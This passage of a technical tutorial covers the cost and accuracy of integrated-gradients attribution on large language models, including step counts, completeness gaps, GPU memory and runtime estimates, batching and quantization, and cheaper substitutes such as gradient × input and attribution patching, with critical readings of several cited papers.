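| Target | Weight | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability | $1-p$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

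The logits of the other tokens add further terms, but the table suggests that a log-probability target reduces the influence of the flat part near the real input when the model is confident there. It does not reduce the influence of the region near the baseline, where the token is usually improbable. With a probability target, both regions have little influence. A step count that works for one target may therefore be too small for another, even with the same model and prompt.

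### Tests on large language models

Few papers report how step count affects results on large generative models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For the first three, the completeness gap hardly changed beyond about 500 steps. Qwen's gap varied more and needed more steps to settle, which the paper tentatively attributes to differences in architecture. The main experiments used 1,000 steps for Qwen and 500 for the others.

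These numbers are 10 and 20 times the 50 steps that Wang, Liu and Ren used for reasoning traces. The test measured only the gap, so 50 steps may still be enough for some purposes. The scores or their order may have settled earlier, or they may still have been changing at 500 steps.

Achara and colleagues checked both the completeness gap and the scores, and needed even more points. When they randomly sampled both positions on the line and reference prompts from the training data, the median gap was 0.065, far above their limit of 0.01 for a target between 0 and 1. They then switched to IG in 32-bit arithmetic and computed a separate integral for each reference prompt.

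For one question, 123 of the baselines used 512 points and the other five used 2,048. The number of points was increased to keep the completeness gap within 0.05 for each baseline and 0.01 on average. The question and the model were the same throughout, so the number of points also depended on the baseline.

The final calculation took

$$123 \times 512 + 5 \times 2{,}048 = 73{,}216$$

gradients, not counting the earlier attempts. Using 2,048 points for every reference would have taken 262,144. The question had about 205 tokens and the model has 3 billion parameters, so 73,216 gradients correspond to about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is as much as the token-by-token attribution matrix for a 100-token answer in the earlier example, and here it explains a single number.

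Most of this computation comes from averaging over 128 baselines. With one baseline and 512 points, the same question would take about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations. The evidence is also limited to one question and a classifier built on a language model, rather than free-form text generation.

### Rankings and group comparisons

Many applications use only the ranking of words by importance. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) detects texts that an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier. It ranks the words by importance, masks the top ones one at a time and measures how much the model's internal representation of the text shifts. A second network then uses these shifts and the importance scores to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

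One experiment used IG to rank the words in news articles after an attack program had replaced some of them with synonyms. The model was RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters. Ranking quality in the table is 1 if all the altered words are at the top of the list.

| Steps | Ranking quality | Detection accuracy | F1 score | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.640 | 79.8% | 0.803 | 0.043 |
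| 25 | 0.644 | 81.2% | 0.813 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.645 | 81.1% | 0.824 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.645 | 82.3% | 0.839 | 0.296 |

The ranking stopped improving after 25 steps, but the F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts found with the share of alarms that were correct, continued to rise. The detector found 92% of the altered texts with 100 steps, compared with 82% with 10, but slightly more of its alarms were false. On 1,000 test texts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the 2.5-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence that more steps help. The running time was about 15 milliseconds plus 2.8 milliseconds per step.

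Tuck and Verma report neither a completeness gap nor a direct comparison of the scores, so the table does not show whether the integral had converged. This may not matter for their purpose, because on the same model, data and attack, their detector was more accurate (88.7%) when it ranked words by the size of a single gradient than when it used IG at any step count.

Comparing averages between groups may also take few steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses attribution patching, which scores a model's internal components instead of its input tokens. Its main analysis averages gradients over seven steps and compares how similar the attributions are. With fewer steps, the measured difference was as follows:

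| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With four steps, the estimated effect was already close to its seven-step value. Two and three steps both gave 0.10, less than half that value, so anyone who stopped when two successive results matched would have underestimated the effect. The estimate was still falling slightly at seven steps, so its exact size remains uncertain.

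Reliable rankings can take thousands of gradients. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Achara and colleagues sampled 1,024 combinations of a reference prompt and a position on the line. The resulting rankings failed their checks, one of which required repeated calculations to share at least 75% of the 20 highest-ranked tokens. Averaging three such samples, for a total of 3,072 gradients per question, produced rankings that passed. Random references add variation that a single fixed baseline would not.

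### Large gradients near an all-zero baseline

*Jacobian Scopes* tested IG with 20 steps on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. It used a right Riemann sum, with points at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and all-zero embeddings as the baseline. The paper reports no completeness gap for these attributions and no results for other step counts.

The models predicted the last word of each of 1,000 story passages. For each passage, the experiment replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger drop means the method found tokens with more influence on the prediction. The main test replaced the embeddings with zeros, and a second test used padding tokens.

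| Model | IG, zeros | Gradient × input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient × input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Using 20 gradients was no better than using one on the Qwen models, and worse on the Llama models. On the Gemma models, the result depended on what replaced the tokens. IG had a large disadvantage on the 1B model, but this disappeared with padding tokens. On a translation task, IG was the best method for Gemma-3 4B when zeros replaced the tokens, with a drop of 1.34 compared with 1.17 for gradient × input. This advantage disappeared with padding tokens.

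*Jacobian Scopes* attributes the poor results to the gradients near the baseline. At positions around 0.01, they were large enough to dominate the integral, and they were concentrated on the first few tokens of the text. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of their meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. In one example, the word "Columbia" should have explained why the model predicted "liberal", but IG gave much more weight to the beginning of the sentence. At positions farther along the line, words such as "and" often scored highest.

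Normalization probably contributes to the size of these gradients. In the earlier example, the first normalization step multiplies them by up to about 50 at the real input and up to about 316 at the baseline, because it divides by a much smaller number there. This does not explain why the first tokens receive most of the attribution.

The paper objects to IG because part of the line is too unlike real text. This objection concerns whether the integral is worth roughly 20 times the computation, not how many steps are needed to calculate it accurately.

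The experiment cannot fully separate these two questions because its numerical error is unknown. Its first point was at 0.05, so it did not sample the region around 0.01, and the right Riemann sum can be inaccurate when the gradient is steepest at the baseline. The paper also scores each token by the length of its vector of IG values instead of their sum, so positive and negative values do not cancel.

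Repeating the calculation with the trapezoidal rule at 20 and 40 intervals would help distinguish the explanations. If the scores agree and the first tokens still dominate, the integral itself is probably the problem. If the scores change substantially, the 20 points were too few. Adding up the values within each embedding would show how much the choice of token score matters, without computing new gradients.

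The objection is reasonable for all-zero embeddings, which match no valid text. But replacing tokens with zeros also creates inputs unlike text, so the main test has a similar weakness. A baseline made from real text would only partly solve the problem, because a point halfway between two token embeddings usually matches no word either. Such a baseline also doesn't guarantee a low step count, since the five references that needed 2,048 points came from text prompts.

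## Memory and running time on billion-parameter models

Integrated gradients can run on a given GPU only if the GPU has enough memory for the run's peak memory, the most it uses at any moment. Otherwise, the program stops with an error. For a run that fits, the operation counts give a rough estimate of the running time.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B matches the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers, embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. In a 16-bit format, each number takes two bytes. One forward and one backward pass over the 1,099 tokens of prompt and answer then need approximately this much memory:

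| Part | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 16 GB |
| Activation memory | 4.3 GB |
| Output scores for the whole vocabulary at every position, in 32 bits | 0.6 GB per copy |
| Gradients for the embeddings | 0.01 GB |
| Gradients for the weights, which IG does not need | 16 GB |

The weights take 16 GB regardless of the text's length. The memory for activations and output grows with that length and with the number of interpolation points run at once.

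### Activation memory per token

Backpropagation needs stored values wherever the forward pass applied a curved function or multiplied two numbers that both depend on the input. To pass a gradient back through a fixed weight matrix, it needs only the matrix. For one token in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the GPU therefore has to keep these values:

| Step | Numbers kept |
|---|---|
| Inputs of the two normalization steps | 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 |
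| Attention's queries, keys, values and outputs | 4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 10,240 |
| Feed-forward step | 3 × 14,336 = 43,008 |
| Total | 61,440 |

The feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, accounts for 70% of the total. It computes two vectors of 14,336 numbers, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. The backward pass needs both vectors and the output of the activation function.

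At two bytes each, the 61,440 numbers take 123 KB. Over 32 layers this comes to 3.9 MB per token, so

$$\text{activation memory} \approx 3.9\ \text{MB} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{points run at once}.$$

The same model's key-value cache takes only 0.13 MB per token when generating text, a thirtieth as much. A GPU with enough memory to generate a long answer can therefore still run out when computing integrated gradients for it. The estimate for integrated gradients is also somewhat too low, because common implementations keep some values in 32 bits, for example in the normalization steps.

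The formula assumes fused attention. Without it, the GPU also stores the attention weights, which form a table comparing every token with every other token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 such tables in each of its 32 layers, and their size grows with the square of the text's length:

| Tokens | Activation memory with fused attention | Extra memory for stored attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 GB | 0.5 GB |
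| 1,099 | 4.3 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4,000 | 16 GB | 33 GB |
| 10,000 | 39 GB | 205 GB |

Fused attention methods such as FlashAttention compute the attention tables in small blocks, discard them and recompute them during the backward pass. The recomputation adds a fifth matrix multiplication to the four that attention's backward pass requires. These methods usually still save time, because the GPU moves much less data to and from its memory.

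IG can use fused attention because it only needs gradients at the embeddings, but methods that use the attention weights need a workaround. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements in a conversation back to earlier messages, partly using attention weights. It saves the vectors that enter each layer and recomputes the attention weights only for the tokens being explained, so it never stores the full tables of weights.

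### Several points in one backward pass

A program can put several points into one batch and run them together. Backpropagation has to start from a single number, so the program adds up the targets of all the points. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input at point $k$, the sum is

$$S = F(x^{(1)}) + F(x^{(2)}) + \dots + F(x^{(b)}).$$

The embeddings at point $k$ affect only the term $F(x^{(k)})$. The derivatives of all other terms with respect to them are zero, so

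$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial x^{(k)}}.$$

One backward pass from $S$ therefore gives each point its own gradient. However, the gradient of a sum of log-probabilities for several output tokens cannot be separated into one gradient per token, because the log-probabilities all depend on the same embeddings.

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the same argument for a method that divides a token's probability among the model's layers instead of the input tokens. Each item in its batch is a single vector, which passes only through the final normalization and the output layer. Nguyen points out that the argument would fail if these vectors also went through attention. It still holds for ordinary IG, where each item is a complete copy of the text, because attention mixes tokens only within a copy. The gradients of different points therefore remain separate.

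In some mixture-of-experts implementations, the result at one point can depend on which other points run in the same batch. This can happen when each expert accepts a limited number of tokens, because tokens from one copy of the input can take places that another copy's tokens would have used.

Because the points are independent, the program can also process them in chunks. It runs a few points, adds their weighted gradients to a running total, and frees the activation memory before the next chunk. The result is the same apart from rounding. The running total takes about 18 MB in 32 bits for the 1,099-token example, so peak memory depends on the chunk size, not the step count. A GPU with enough memory for one point can therefore process 1,000 points one at a time, which takes 1,000 times as long.

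### The output layer

The output layer computes one score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For Llama-3.1-8B, these scores take 0.5 MB per position at 32-bit precision, and the software may hold several copies while it converts them to log-probabilities and computes gradients. Nguyen identifies this output as the main practical burden of running many points together and computes it in chunks.

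Output scores can take up enough memory to limit a method even when it computes no gradients. As a baseline, Tang and colleagues used ContextCite, which removes different parts of the context and measures how the probability of the answer changes. Each attribution took 64 forward passes, and they found that memory limited them more than time. They therefore allowed at most 32,768 tokens in a batch and retried with a quarter of the batch size when memory ran out. With Llama's vocabulary, the output scores for a full batch still take up 8.4 GB at 16 bits each.

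A small model with a large vocabulary can need far more memory than its weights take up. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 in an 8-bit format. Its weights take little more than 1 GB, but evaluation without gradients used up to 23.2 GB. The likely reason is Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, twice as large as Llama's.

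IG needs the output only at positions that predict a token being explained. If a program skips the other positions, each copy of the output takes 0.5 MB instead of 0.6 GB when explaining one token, and about 50 MB for the 100-token answer.

### Freezing the weights

Freezing the weights marks them as not needing gradients. This avoids up to 16 GB of weight gradients and also reduces activation memory. Computing weight gradients requires keeping the input of every weight matrix, which adds about 22,500 numbers per token and layer. That is 37% more than IG needs. PyTorch, the library most researchers use, keeps these inputs unless the weights are frozen, even if the program only requests gradients for the embeddings.

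Freezing the model's parameters has no disadvantage for IG and takes one line of code, so it is a good first thing to check when a user runs out of memory.

### Recomputing activations

Gradient checkpointing stores only the input of each layer and discards everything else. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward again to restore the missing values. In the example with 1,099 tokens, this reduces activation memory to about a tenth:

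| Points run at once | All activations kept | With checkpointing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 8 | 35 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 50 | 216 GB | 21 GB |

Checkpointing requires a second forward computation, which raises the work by 50%, from $4N$ to $6N$ operations per token. Smaller chunks save memory without this extra work, so they are worth trying first. Checkpointing becomes useful when even a single point does not fit in memory. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, one point takes 39 GB of activation memory in addition to the 16 GB of weights, which is too much for a 48 GB card. Checkpointing reduces the activation memory to about 4 GB.

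Sharing forward passes saves almost half of the operations needed for an attribution matrix with 100 output tokens, because all 100 backward passes use the same stored activations. Checkpointing removes this saving if each backward pass recomputes the layers separately. The software can avoid this only by running the backward passes together, so that it recomputes each layer once for all of them.

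### Four-bit weights

Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their memory to about a quarter. The saving for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly smaller, because common software leaves the embedding table and the output layer in 16 bits, so the weights take between 5 and 6 GB. Activation memory stays at 3.9 MB per token, since the software converts the weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication. This conversion takes extra time. The IG attributions also describe the compressed model rather than the original.

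The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 takes about 4 GB when quantized to four bits, so an 8 GB card can load it and generate text. But attribution also needs about 3.7 MB of activation memory per token for each point. With 50 points at once, a prompt of only 50 tokens takes about 9 GB, and the attribution fails. Running one point at a time reduces this to less than 0.2 GB, so on such a card chunking helps more than compressing the weights further.

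Larger models can also run on one GPU this way. Llama-3.1-70B takes 140 GB in 16 bits. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* ran it in four bits on one 80 GB A100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU, and applied several attribution methods to it, including IG. By the same calculation as above, Llama-3.1-70B needs about 19 MB of activation memory per token, five times as much as the smaller model.

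### Several GPUs and mixture-of-experts models

If a model does not fit on one GPU, the software can place some layers on one GPU and the rest on another. Two 80 GB GPUs can hold Llama-3.1-70B in 16 bits, with about 20 GB left for everything else. The second GPU waits for the first GPU's output in the forward pass, and the first waits for the second in the backward pass. One GPU is therefore always idle unless the software keeps several chunks of points in progress at the same time.

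The alternative is to split every weight matrix across the GPUs, so that they all work on the same layer at once. This shortens each pass, but the GPUs have to exchange results several times per layer, so it works well only with fast connections between them.

Mixture-of-experts models need the most GPUs relative to their computation, because different tokens use different experts and all the experts have to be available. In the earlier example with 400 billion parameters, the weights take 800 GB in 16 bits, which fills ten 80 GB GPUs before any activations are stored. In four bits, the weights take about 200 GB.

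### From operations to seconds

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real programs reach only part of this, so the estimates below assume 150 trillion. They use the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token prompt, a 100-token answer and 50 steps:

| Task | Operations | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.9 s |
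| Gradient × input, summed target | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.2 s |
| IG, summed target | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 12 s |
| IG, one row per sentence | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | 34 s |
| IG, attribution matrix, shared forward passes | $8.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 9 min |
| IG, attribution matrix, token by token | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 19 min |

IG with a summed target takes 100 times as many operations as generating the answer, but only about 13 times as long, because most of the generation time goes to reading weights from memory. For each new token, the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights, which takes about 8 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second. It then performs only $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations, which take a tenth of a millisecond. In IG, the GPU reads the weights once per pass and uses them for all 1,099 tokens.

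This comparison applies to a single user. Companies that serve many users generate many answers in parallel, so they produce many tokens each time they read the weights. For them, the cost ratio is closer to the ratio of operations.

Greater numerical precision can take much more time. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the A100's peak speed drops to 19.5 trillion operations per second. The summed target would take at least 90 seconds instead of 12, and the weights and activations would need twice as much memory. It therefore makes sense to recompute only a few gradients in 32 bits as a check, unless they differ from the lower-precision ones.

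### When batching shortens the wait

Running several points together saves time only if a single point leaves part of the GPU unused. At the speeds assumed above, reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic for about 75 tokens. A pass over fewer tokens is no faster, because the GPU still has to read all the weights.

For a 20-token question, running 50 points one at a time requires 100 passes of at least 8 milliseconds each, or 0.8 seconds. A single batch of all 50 points contains 1,000 tokens and takes about 0.2 seconds. The actual saving is often larger because the software also needs time to start each of the many small calculations in a pass.

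With the 1,099-token text, one pass takes about 117 milliseconds, of which reading the weights accounts for at most 8. Batching can therefore save no more than about 7% of the time, but processing eight points at once takes 30 GB more activation memory than processing one. Small chunks of points are therefore the better choice for long texts.

Using more GPUs shortens the wait in either case. If each of eight GPUs has its own copy of the model and handles an eighth of the points, the summed target takes about 1.5 seconds instead of 12. The total GPU time stays the same, and so does the rental price if the GPUs are billed by the second. For a large set of texts, it is simpler to give each GPU different texts, as Tang and colleagues did with eight A100s.

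In their measurements on one A100, ContextCite's 64 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took an average of 9.5 seconds for one set of conversations and 25.5 seconds for a set with longer ones. IG with 32 steps and frozen weights also takes 64 passes in total, so it should take about as long.

### Memory for gradients in a translation study

Maka and colleagues measured how much more memory a model needs to compute gradients. They studied which attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) help a model translate words whose meaning depends on earlier sentences. The model compares a correct translation with versions in which one word is wrong. A backward pass then shows how changing each attention weight would affect the comparison.

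The largest model was EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 18 GB in bfloat16. The measurements below come from an H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and cover complete test sets of 8,000 to 14,000 examples. Plain evaluation processed two examples at a time, while the gradient runs processed one.

| Test set | Versions per example | Evaluation | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
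| French pronouns | 2 | 25 min, 24.2 GB | 43 min, 51.1 GB |
| German pronouns | 3 | 26 min, 25.7 GB | 39 min, 58.3 GB |
| Polish verb phrases | 9 | 46 min, 32.3 GB | 39 min, 73.2 GB |

Computing gradients more than doubled peak memory, even with half the batch size. Running time changed much less. IG would need a somewhat different amount of memory because its backward pass continues to the embeddings and does not need gradients for the attention weights. The German set took 39 minutes, so IG with 50 steps would take about 33 hours at the same speed.

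Maka and colleagues still saved time by using a single gradient to choose which combinations of attention head and word relation to test. Testing every combination separately would have taken 5,824 GPU-hours for the German set. Testing only the most promising 3% took 175 GPU-hours.

### Sixteen steps on Llama-3.1-8B

The most direct measurement of IG comes from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative in one word, and the experiment timed several methods for explaining that word. It ran on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU with 48 GB. These are the average times per review:

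| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 s | 0.38 s |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 s | 0.80 s |
| IG | 6.45 s | 9.05 s |

IG with 16 steps, run in two chunks of eight, took 10 times as long as gradient × input on Llama and 11 times as long on Mistral. The paper describes this setting as a compromise between stable scores and memory use. The ratios are below 16 because part of the running time does not depend on the number of gradients. If running time grows linearly with the number of steps, the Llama figures imply a fixed 0.24 seconds plus 0.39 seconds per step, so 50 steps would take about 20 seconds.

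This takes longer than the time estimated from the operation count. For a review of 300 tokens, 16 steps require about $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or one second at the speed assumed earlier. The times in the earlier table are therefore underestimates, and a real program may take several times as long.

At selected layers, the paper's own Grad-ELLM method multiplies together the gradient at the attention output, the vectors that attention passes on, and a measure of similarity between tokens. It needs only one gradient.

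The paper also tests how faithful the scores are to the model's behavior. It randomly replaces embeddings with zeros, using the attribution scores to set each token's chance of staying or disappearing. Sufficiency is high if the prediction survives when mostly high-scoring tokens remain. Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction changes a lot when they disappear. The table gives averages over five data sets:

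| Model | Measure | IG | Gradient × input | Grad-ELLM | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sufficiency | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.487 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.779 |
| Mistral-7B | Sufficiency | 0.458 | 0.467 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Mistral-7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Sufficiency | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
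| Llama-3.1-70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.377 |

IG and gradient × input gave almost equal results throughout, so IG's 15 additional gradients brought no visible benefit. Tests that delete or insert tokens in order of their scores slightly favored gradient × input on both smaller models. However, 16 steps may be too few to approximate the integral accurately, and running IG with enough steps to converge could give a different result.

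The comprehensiveness scores warrant some caution. IG did no better than random scores on Mistral, and both IG and gradient × input did slightly worse than random on the 70-billion-parameter model. Grad-ELLM has the highest comprehensiveness on all three models, but it has an advantage because its number of layers was chosen for each data set and model using the same measures that evaluate it.

### Runtime and memory of HETA

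HETA, the method that combines curvature, masking and attention, needs more memory than a single gradient. To measure curvature, the software differentiates the gradient once more, so it has to keep the intermediate values of the backward pass as well as those of the forward pass. Pramanik and colleagues report these figures for one A100 with 80 GB:

| Model | Tokens | Full HETA | Reduced HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
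| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,024 | 0.31 s, 24.0 GB | 0.18 s, 16.1 GB |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,024 | 0.46 s, 53.2 GB | 0.25 s, 31.7 GB |
| Phi-3 14B | 1,024 | 0.52 s, 47.0 GB | 0.28 s, 30.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2,048 | 2.36 s, 74.5 GB | 1.24 s, 49.7 GB |

The times are per text, measured in batches of eight texts for the first three models and four for the largest. On the largest model, even full HETA measured curvature only in the last six layers. The reduced version of HETA approximates the curvature and divides the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which saves 33% to 40% of the memory and more than 40% of the time. Windows are less suitable for IG, because a model given only 512 tokens may make a different prediction. Running the integration points in chunks saves memory without changing the text.

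The reported absolute times are implausibly short. The algorithm as printed masks each input token in turn and reruns the model. For 1,024 tokens and a model with 6 billion parameters, this takes about $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, even if each run reuses all results from before the masked token. An A100 at its peak speed would need 20 seconds, but the reported time is 0.46 seconds. The experiment may have masked only some of the tokens or several at once.

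Other figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the same 455 seconds per 1,000 texts for GPT-J at 512 and at 1,024 tokens. It also reports that Phi-3 needs less memory than GPT-J, although Phi-3 has more than twice as many parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model cannot fit on an 80 GB card in 16 bits, so its weights must have been compressed or partly stored elsewhere. The table is more useful for comparing the two versions of HETA than for predicting how long the method takes.

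Pramanik and colleagues put HETA's running time at about 1.4 times that of gradient-based methods, but they publish no measured time for IG. They also compare the quality of the methods' scores. With GPT-J, on a test of long-range word relations, HETA scored 10.3 on the Soft-NC measure and IG scored 1.87. The difference was much smaller in a test that deletes tokens in order of importance, where HETA scored 0.60 and IG scored 0.52.

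Soft-NC is unreliable for such a comparison. It removes tokens at random, with probabilities based on their scores, so a method with higher average scores changes more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that random scores involved 80 words on average and IG 18. Random scores beat IG on the companion measure, Soft-NS, by 0.132 to 0.089. The paper's own measures correct for this by fixing the expected number of words.

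HETA's reported results on a third measure contradict the measure's definition. The measure scales all scores to a total of 1, then subtracts the total for a distracting passage from the total for the relevant tokens. HETA's scores are never negative, so the result cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10. The deletion test is therefore the most credible evidence that HETA finds important tokens better than IG, and it shows a modest advantage.

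## Cheaper substitutes for the full integral

A single-gradient method needs a fiftieth of the computation of integrated gradients with 50 steps. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 100-token answer, it produces a full attribution matrix with one forward pass and 100 backward passes. At the speed assumed there, this takes about 11 seconds instead of nine minutes.

Gradient × input is the simplest substitute for the full integral and needs only a single backward pass. Attribution patching applies the same method to a model's internal components. Layer-wise relevance propagation also runs a single backward pass but changes some of the rules used to compute it.

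### Gradient × input as a first-order approximation

A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Expanding the target around the real input $x$ and evaluating the result at the baseline $x'$ gives

$$F(x') \approx F(x) + \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and rearranging gives

$$F(x) - F(x') \approx \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

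Each term on the right is the gradient × input score of one coordinate. The scores add up to the amount the target would change between the baseline and the input if it followed its tangent line at the input. The largest omitted term is $-\frac{1}{2}(x - x')^\top H (x - x')$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the input. Gradient × input is therefore exact for a linear target and inaccurate when the slope changes along the line.

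The function $F(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply and then levels off. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 it rises by 0.993, while its slope falls from 5 to 0.034.

| Gradients used | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| One, at the input | 0.034 |
| One, at the midpoint | 0.410 |
| Two Gauss–Legendre points | 0.918 |
| Three Gauss–Legendre points | 0.989 |
| Exact | 0.993 |

Gradient × input misses 97% of the change. Adding the second-order term at the same point raises the estimate only to 0.118, and it takes derivatives up to the ninth order to come within 5%. Three gradients spread along the line do better because one of them falls on the steep part.

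### Networks for which one gradient is exact

For some functions a single gradient gives the exact integral. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, cited earlier for its step counts, is mainly about such functions. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves that one gradient is enough if the baseline is zero and the function is positively homogeneous, which means that for some $k \geq 1$

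$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the gradient at position $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at the input. The integral is then easy:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

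The function $x_1^2 x_2$ from the first worked example has $k = 3$. Gradient × input gave 24 and 12 there, and dividing by 3 gives the exact scores of 8 and 4.

A ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, has $k = 1$. The input to each ReLU then keeps the same sign along the line from zero to the real input, so the gradient is constant along that line. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, average pooling and max pooling, but not a final softmax, so the target has to be a logit.

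These networks are designed for using attributions during training, for example to penalize a model for relying on the wrong features. The paper cites a case in which computing IG at every training step increased training time thirty-fold. Removing the networks' bias terms had little effect on accuracy in the two application areas tested.

### Why transformers do not qualify

Llama models already have no bias terms in their linear layers, but other parts of a transformer violate the condition:

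- Doubling the input of a normalization step leaves its output almost unchanged.
- Attention scores are products of queries and keys. Doubling both quadruples the scores, and softmax then concentrates the attention on fewer tokens.
- The activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a logistic function, follows no fixed power. Going from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by 2.41, and going from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 2.23.
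- Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. At the first layer, this adds the embedding, which scales with $\alpha$, to a normalized layer's output, which hardly does.

No single $k$ fits all of these, so no constant factor turns gradient × input into IG.

Normalization also affects the total. With an all-zero baseline, the gradient × input scores add up to

$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha x)\right|_{\alpha = 1},$$

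the target's slope at the very end of the line. Making all embeddings 1% larger barely changes the normalized vectors, so this slope can be close to zero even if the target rose a great deal earlier on.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms want to know which components, such as attention heads or feed-forward neurons, produce a given behavior. A common test is indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

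Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. It runs the model on this prompt but replaces one head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, such as one with different names. The change in the log-probability of "Mary" is that head's effect. Patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ forward passes, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes.

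Attribution patching, which Nanda (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the effects together. If a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, and $M$ is the target, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Apart from the sign, this is gradient × input with the contrasting activation as the baseline. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

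Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. With frozen weights, measuring every head separately takes roughly 340 times as much computation as attribution patching, and measuring every neuron separately takes about 150,000 times as much.

The estimates can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections between components. The estimates correlated weakly with the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. For one extreme edge, they plotted the target while moving the activation toward its contrasting value. The curve flattened, so the tangent at the start overshot. The estimate can also be too small, because a component with a real effect gets no credit when its gradient is zero. *SAGE* (2024) gives this as the reason for averaging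 several gradients.

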